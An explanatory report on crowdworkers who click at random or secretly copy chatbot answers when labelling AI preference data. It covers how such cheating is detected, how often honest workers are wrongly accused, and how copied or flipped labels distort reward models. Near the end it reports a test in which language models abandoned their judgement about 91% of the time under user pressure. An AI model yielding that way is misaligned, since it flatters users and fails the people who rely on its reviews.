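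### Clicks and timing

Records of how people work can expose shortcuts that their answers alone do not. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2021) recorded mouse movements, clicks and time spent on each item in two jobs on Appen's platform. One of the researchers worked for Appen.

In the first job, 258 workers drew boxes around the people in photographs. Slower mouse movements and more time spent on a box were associated with better work. A program trained on the mouse movements, the times and features of the photographs classified individual boxes as good or bad with 70% accuracy. Calling every box good would have been right 61% of the time, so the mouse and timing data helped only a little. When the program judged all of a worker's boxes in one photograph together, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 66% for always guessing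 "good".

The second job asked 427 workers to label the emotion in each line of a dialogue. Because honest workers could disagree about the labels, the researchers looked for signs that nobody had read the line. Their software flagged a line if the worker spent less than half a second on it, did not click or press a key, and did not select any of its answer buttons in the usual way. It flagged 55% of the 49,395 lines, most of which had taken less than a tenth of a second. One worker labelled all 14 lines of a dialogue "neutral" within about a tenth of a second of a single right-click, which suggests that the worker used a tool to fill them in.

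The researchers then inspected 200 flagged lines and 200 unflagged lines by hand, and agreed with the software on 90% of them. They judged 14 of the flagged lines to be acceptable, including some by workers who had used a tool to fill in a default answer and then corrected it where necessary. They judged 26 of the unflagged lines to be suspicious, including some by a worker who had manually chosen "anger" for every line in one dialogue and "joy" for every line in another. If the sample is representative, about 57% of the labels in this job were suspicious.

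The inspectors relied largely on the same records as the software, so the 90% figure is not independent proof of cheating. The default answer, "neutral", was also a reasonable label for many lines. But the timings are strong evidence that people labelled many of the lines without reading them.

Suspicious and normal work often came from the same person. About 35% of the dialogues contained both, so using a single check to accept or reject a whole dialogue would have kept bad labels or discarded good ones. Behavioural records are less useful for detecting chatbot use, because a worker who reads a chatbot's suggestion and then selects it still spends time on the item and leaves an ordinary click.

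### Correcting for a chatbot's answers

Zhang and colleagues adapted peer prediction to labelling jobs where workers may copy a chatbot. Ordinary peer prediction rewards workers for agreeing with one another, so it also rewards those who copy the same chatbot. The adapted version rewards only agreement that the chatbot's answers do not explain.

The requester starts by asking a language model to label the same items, and calls its answers Z. The software sorts the items by Z and compares workers only within each group. For each possible pair of answers, it calculates

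P(Xi, Xj | Z) − P(Xi | Z) P(Xj | Z)

where Xi and Xj are two workers' answers to the same item. The first term is how often that pair of answers occurs when the model has answered Z. The second is how often it would occur if the two workers' answers were unrelated within that group. If the difference is positive, the software counts the pair as an agreement.

The software then scores each worker using two items on which the model gave the same answer, called the bonus question and the penalty question. The worker earns a point if their answer to the bonus question matches a randomly chosen co-worker's, and loses a point if it matches that co-worker's answer to the penalty question. The second kind of match cannot come from judging the same item well, because the two answers concern different items. The final score is the average over many such draws.

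A small example shows what this changes. Four workers choose between responses A and B on eight items.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers (Z) | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Two careful workers | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Two copiers | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

Without the correction, both pairs get the same score of 0.5. Each pair agrees on all eight items, but would agree on half of them by chance because each worker chooses A half the time.

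With the correction, the software analyses the four items where the model chose A separately. The careful workers both choose A on three of them (75%) and B on the fourth. Unrelated workers with the same habits would both choose A on 56% (0.75 × 0.75), a difference of 0.19. The difference for both choosing B is also 0.19, so the careful workers' score is about 0.38. The two copiers choose A every time, so their actual and expected agreement are both 100% and their score is zero. A copier compared with a careful worker also scores zero. The items where the model chose B give the same results.

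The careful workers get their score from items 4 and 8, where they agree with each other but not with the model. If careful workers and the model always gave the same answer, everyone would score zero and the method could not tell workers apart.

### How well the correction worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference comparisons. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all recruited on Prolific, had rated each pair of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each person rated about 180 pairs. A second dataset contained 3,459 social-media comments, and five Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each was hateful, offensive or toxic.

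Nobody knew which of these people had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. One kind submitted a language model's answers for every item, another answered at random, and a third gave the most common label on 90% of items. Each kind's share of the crowd varied from trial to trial, between 0 and 20%.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen cheater as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest worker. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average AUC when the cheaters who used a model copied GPT-4's answers.

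| Labels | Zhang and colleagues' method | Same method without the correction | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Toxic | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Hateful | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Offensive | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The correction made a large difference for preferences but little for the other labels. It also prevented the worst failures. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, Dawid–Skene's AUC was 0.41 or lower, so it tended to rank honest workers as more suspicious than cheaters. The new method's AUC was 0.77 or higher in nine tenths of the preference trials.

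Dawid–Skene did much better on preferences when the cheaters copied models other than GPT-4. Its AUC was 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 0.92 to 0.97 for three small open models, equalling or beating the new method in every case. These models' answers probably differed enough from people's to make the cheaters stand out. GPT-4's preferences, by contrast, were more closely related to human ones than two experts' preferences were to each other. Today's models are far more capable than any of the five tested, so the GPT-4 result is probably the better guide to current cheating.

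The method's strongest guarantee covers every kind of cheating, but only if the answers the requester gets from a model account for nearly all the similarity between cheaters. In the tests they did not, and even two separate sets of answers from the same model remained related after the correction. A weaker guarantee covers workers who either judge an item honestly or answer it by copying or guessing. It does not cover workers who form an opinion and then adjust it after seeing the model's answer.

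The weaker guarantee also requires that, after the correction, honest workers still have more in common with one another than copiers do. This held in almost every comparison but failed for GPT-4 on preferences, where a pair of copiers scored 0.26 and a pair of honest workers 0.23. The AUC was still 0.85, probably because copiers made up at most a fifth of the crowd, so the software mostly compared them with honest workers. If most workers copied GPT-4, the copiers could score higher than the honest workers.

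A requester who samples a different model from the one the workers use removes less of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several models and keeping each worker's lowest score. This worked well when the simulated cheaters chose between two models and the requester had answers from both. In most of the tests, sampling a model's answers to half of the items was enough to beat the uncorrected method.

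Tests on real cheaters or with current models appear to be lacking. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, but its theorems do not cover participants who collude. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's answers could pass for a human annotator's. The model was statistically equivalent to a person at rating films, but the test could not establish this for judging the truth of political statements. Copying may therefore be hardest to detect where answers depend on taste, as they often do in preference data.

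### What an AUC of 0.85 means for honest workers

An AUC of 0.85 measures how well a method ranks cheaters above honest workers, not the share of accusations that are correct. The requester still has to decide how suspicious a score must be before acting on it. The number of wrongful accusations depends on that choice and on how many workers cheat.

Suppose the suspicion scores of honest workers and cheaters follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.85, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers catches about 43% of cheaters. The table applies these rates to a crowd of 1,000.

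| Cheaters in the crowd | Cheaters flagged | Honest workers flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 49 | 85% |
| 50 | 21 | 48 | 69% |
| 200 | 86 | 40 | 32% |

When cheaters are rare, most of the people flagged are honest, because even a small percentage of a large honest majority is many people. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of honest workers doesn't solve the problem. In a crowd with 50 cheaters, it would flag only about ten of the 50 cheaters, along with about ten honest people. Even with an AUC of 0.95, the same cut-off would flag about as many honest workers as cheaters in a crowd with 20 cheaters.

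Real scores may not follow a bell curve. In the preference test, some of the original workers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few may have cheated and that others may have received difficult items. Honest workers with unusual tastes could also score badly, because the method gives higher scores to workers who agree with others. Their scores would stay low however many items they labelled.

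Adding a second, independent source of evidence reduces false accusations much more than slightly improving the ranking does. If another check had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, flagging only workers who failed both would catch about nine of the 50 cheaters and wrongly flag two or three honest people. Bank details or identity checks are more likely to be independent of the answers than a second statistic calculated from the same labels, which might penalise workers for the same unusual opinions.

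A requester can also protect the data without accusing anyone. When KhudaBukhsh and his co-authors counted each suspicious group as one rater, they removed most of the distortion from the averages. An honest person wrongly placed in such a group would lose some influence over the result, but could keep their pay and account.

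## What evasion does to preference data

A worker who clicks at random and a worker who copies a chatbot both hide their own preferences from the developer, but they do different kinds of damage. Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and a share r of workers click at random. Half of the random clicks go to A, so the recorded share for A is

(1 − r)p + r/2

If 60% of careful workers prefer option A to option B, and 30% of all workers click at random, A's expected share of the votes is 57%. Random clicking shrinks A's expected lead but can't turn it into a loss, however many workers do it.

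Now suppose that a share m of workers instead copy a chatbot that picks A with probability q. The recorded share becomes

(1 − m)p + mq

If 60% of people prefer A to B, but 30% of workers copy a chatbot that picks A only 10% of the time, A gets 45% of the votes and B wins. A tie would take only 20% of workers copying. If 90% of people preferred A, half the workers would have to copy the chatbot to produce a tie, so copying reverses close comparisons most easily.

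A chatbot that agrees with the majority also distorts the data by making the preference look stronger than it is. The table shows the effect on a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the recorded shares exactly.

| Workers | Recorded share for A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 |
| 30% click at random | 57% | 0.28 |
| 30% copy a chatbot that picks A 10% of the time | 45% | −0.20 |
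| 30% copy a chatbot that picks A 90% of the time | 69% | 0.80 |

A developer can make up for random clicking by buying more labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a training method that corrects for random errors needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors, where ε is the share of labels that are reversed. If 30% of workers click at random, they reverse about 15% of labels, and the developer needs about twice as many. If 30% instead copy the chatbot that picks B, buying more labels from the same workforce only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

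Many datasets have just one label per pair of responses, so there is no majority vote for copied labels to overturn. The reward model learns what preferred responses have in common across thousands of pairs. Copying therefore does the most harm when the chatbot consistently differs from people, for example by favouring longer answers. If its disagreements with people followed no pattern, they would act much like random errors.

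### Training on random errors

Most experiments on this question flip labels, recording the worse response as the better one. Workers who click at random reverse only half of their labels, so flipping 20% of labels does the same damage as having 40% of workers click at random.

Small amounts of random error in preference labels do fairly little harm. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer people in a dialogue, with up to half of the preference labels wrong. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how often a larger model scored the trained model's responses above its responses from before training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10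 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

The researchers tried three kinds of error: flipping labels at random, making more mistakes on close pairs, and adding random errors to the scores behind the preferences. All three did similar harm, and they concluded that the amount of error matters more than its type. But none of the three consistently favoured one sort of response, so this conclusion does not extend to workers who copy the same chatbot.

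Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of labels, the same error rate as if 80% of workers clicked at random. Their models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.88 with DPO, and to 0.78 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Correcting for the flipped labels raised these scores to 0.99 and 0.94. The task was unusually easy because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone. They also gave the method the true error rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

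*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels with arbitrary ones, which resembles random clicking more closely than reversing them does. On one benchmark, a reward model was right 80% of the time when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary, 76% when half were, and 72% when three-quarters were. When all the labels were arbitrary, it was right 53% of the time, close to guessing.

A newer experiment found a larger loss but also showed that developers can recover it. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained language models on 19,852 comparisons, flipped some of the labels at random, and compared the results with a model trained on the same data without flipped labels, using a reward model as the judge. Ordinary DPO won 46% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Two methods that give less weight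 to suspect labels, or partly reverse them, won between 53% and 55% of the time at every error rate. They also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage does not come from correcting the added errors.

A developer running a standard accuracy test may not notice the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but flipping 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the larger model's gap required flipping 33% of labels.

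Errors did more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the difference in scores between preferred and rejected responses almost disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Test items need clear answers, so a worker who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the close ones can pass the tests and still make the most harmful errors.

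Random errors can also introduce bias. As Wu raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score from the reward model rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With less information about quality in the labels, the model's scores depended more on length.

### Errors that lean one way

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) allows a direct comparison between random and systematic errors. Its researchers trained a language model on Anthropic's comparisons after flipping some labels, either at random or so that they favoured shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model identified the preferred response; guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed for data with errors.

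| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With both methods, flipping 20% of labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The individual figures are somewhat unreliable, since DPO did worse with 10% of labels flipped by length than with 20%. But length-based flips did more harm than random ones at every rate, and at 20% and above they made Dr. DPO less accurate than guessing. The paper's own method was less affected, but with 20% of labels flipped, its accuracy was still lower for length-based flips (58.3%) than for random ones (64.9%).

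Corrections that work well for random errors may fail here because they use the model being trained to identify labels that look wrong. If the errors have trained the model to favour short responses, it will not flag a label that wrongly favours one. In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied the errors to a feature unrelated to people's real preferences. Ordinary training then learned preferences that were on average about 34 degrees away from the true direction, compared with 22 degrees for random errors. Their correction reduced the 34 degrees only to 32, while training on correct labels gave about 9.

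Training can amplify a small bias in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that people slightly favour longer responses and that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies this preference. In an extreme case, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that reward models strongly favoured planted content when coordinated, deliberately misleading pairs made up 1 to 5% of a dataset. Workers who copy a chatbot to save time aren't trying to promote particular content, so each of their labels would probably do less harm.

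None of these experiments used labels that workers had actually copied. Flipping labels by length imitates only one bias that a chatbot might have, and a real chatbot may have the opposite bias or differ from people in several ways at once. The results support the view that consistent errors are worse than random ones, but a developer can't use them to work out how much performance it would lose if 10% of its workers used a chatbot.

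### What audits of real datasets find

Audits find many doubtful labels but usually can't show how they arose. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-finding software on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF (labelled by people and models together), 3.6% of HelpSteer (labelled by people) and 6.1% of UltraFeedback (labelled by a model). It also flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, both datasets of human preferences.

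The two highest figures are poor evidence of the kinds of cheating that worry developers today. SHP takes its preferences from votes on Reddit, so it had no paid labellers who could cheat. Anthropic published HH-RLHF in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so its workers could not have copied from ChatGPT. The software flags labels that look unlikely given the rest of the data, and people with unusual tastes produce such labels too.

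Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on a set of chatbot conversations disagreed with experts' reference labels. On the same set, 15 to 34% of a language model's preferences disagreed with them. Some of these disagreements are mistakes, and others may be choices on which reasonable people would differ.

Even honest workers are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had scored responses to many prompts. The typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated in PRISM, and on about a third in PluriHarms. A requester that treated this much inconsistency as proof of cheating would have to accuse most of its workers.

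Asking workers to explain their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 people on Prolific choose between AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and asked why it was better. In 91% of 200 such trials, they didn't object. Some may have noticed but said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch. Still, their explanations for responses they had rejected were no different in length or timing from their genuine ones.

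Requesters can corrupt more labels than their workers do. Wu recounts that a bug in UltraFeedback's scoring went unnoticed for months after the dataset was released. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### What agreement between workers can show

Low agreement can come from real disagreement or from careless labelling, and the two can look identical in the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and everyone labels carefully. Two labels on that pair will match 58% of the time. Now suppose 90% of people prefer A, but half of all labels are random clicks. The recorded share for A is again 70%, and two labels again match 58% of the time. A requester who sees only these labels can't tell which case produced them.

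Agreement is often this low in real preference data. The HH-RLHF researchers agreed with their labellers on only about 63% of comparisons, and Wu's participants on Prolific agreed with the dataset's labels on 56%. Clear test items and repeated items can help tell the two cases apart, but Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that suggests many honest people would sometimes change their answer to a repeated item.

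High agreement is reassuring only if people reached their answers independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used ten language models as judges and found that the errors of any two had an average correlation of 0.21. Since n judges with correlation ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, these ten were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 4.6. If every worker copied the same answer from the same chatbot, the correlation would be 1, and a hundred workers would provide no more information than one.

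When judges share the same errors, one AI system can look better than another when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored these shared errors. A developer comparing two versions of its model could make the same mistake if its human raters secretly used chatbots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different chatbots also share errors, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. As chatbots improve, workers who copy them will make fewer mistakes, but may more often make the same ones as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the two types agreed with each other more than with human labels.

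Crowdworkers can also share a bias without copying answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions change many workers' judgments of responses at once. For example, if long shifts made everyone impatient with detailed answers, their labels would look coordinated even though nobody had cheated.

### Does undeclared model use matter?

AI developers can reply that a few copied labels hardly matter, because they filter their data, pay experts to review it and already train on preferences made by language models. Many researchers openly use UltraFeedback, a dataset of such preferences. A worker who copies a chatbot may therefore only be supplying labels the developer would willingly have generated itself.

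Some evidence supports this view. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agreed with human labellers about as often as those labellers agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with the labellers less often. In an experiment described in *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed the human labels that a model disputed, which were about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summary comparisons. Training on the altered labels worked better than training on the originals, which suggests that the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

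The argument about filtering is weaker. Liu and colleagues write that the industry relies on an honour code or on laborious checks by experts, and that engineers who receive human labels usually treat them as the gold standard. The OpenAI contractors' accounts show that some projects have reviewers who look for AI use, but a reviewer has little evidence to judge by when a label is a single click.

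Automatic filters that compare labels with a model's predictions can catch random clicks, because many of those contradict the model. A label copied from a similar model would usually agree with the prediction and pass. The filter might remove honest workers with unusual tastes and keep those who used a chatbot. Even with random errors, such filters make many mistakes. When Luo and colleagues trained their language model, their method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the others.

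Secrecy also matters because a developer that knows a model made a label can choose a better model, keep the label separate from human ones and avoid using it to test a related system. If the worker hides the model's role, the developer pays for a human judgement and uses the model's label as if it were one. How much this matters depends on how the label is used.

#### Correctness

Copying a chatbot's answers may do little harm, or even help, when a comparison has a correct answer that the chatbot usually gets right. Three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote. If all three copy a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, they reach 95%, although the developer has overpaid for those labels.

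When workers copy a chatbot, adding more of them doesn't improve the labels. A majority vote of seven independent workers who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 97% of the time, whereas seven workers copying a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would stay at 95% and always miss the same items. Those items are especially valuable to a developer whose new model already performs as well as the chatbot, because the developer hires experts to find the mistakes that models still make. An expert who copies a chatbot will not find them.

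#### Personal taste

For questions of taste, the developer wants to know what people prefer, so a chatbot's answer is no improvement on the worker's. In the earlier example, 40% of people preferred response B. If 30% of workers copied a chatbot that usually picked A, only 31% of the labels would favour B. The reward model would still correctly rank A above B, but it would underestimate how many people prefer B. Zhang and colleagues consider model use especially worrying in this kind of work because it conflicts with the aim of collecting varied and authentic human opinions.

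A developer that wants a generally pleasant style, and has little interest in differences between groups of users, may still decide that a model's taste is good enough. It can then ask a model openly, at lower cost. Undeclared copying does much more harm if the developer bought human labels to learn how tastes differ between countries, or to check whether its model-made preferences match those of real people.

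#### Safety checks

Undeclared copying is most harmful when the human's job is to catch a model's mistakes. Suppose an automated filter misses 10% of harmful responses and a careful human reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of harmful responses get past both. If the reviewer copies a chatbot that misses the same responses as the filter, 10% would get through, and the records would still list them as approved by a person.

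Copying can also make a model look safer or more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with a language model's suggestions on the screen. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. These workers could reject the suggestions, so workers who simply copied the model's answers would presumably inflate its score even more.

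Chatbots may be particularly poor judges of faults they share, such as flattery, which some contractors on OpenAI projects are paid to look for. Wu tested how often language models switch their choice under pressure from a user. After each model had chosen the better of two responses, the experimenter said the other was much better and suggested reconsidering. The typical model switched about 91% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often, but a contractor who used one of the tested models to look for flattery would have been relying on a judge with the same fault.

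Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For safety work, a developer would need people to label those examples under supervision, without access to a chatbot.
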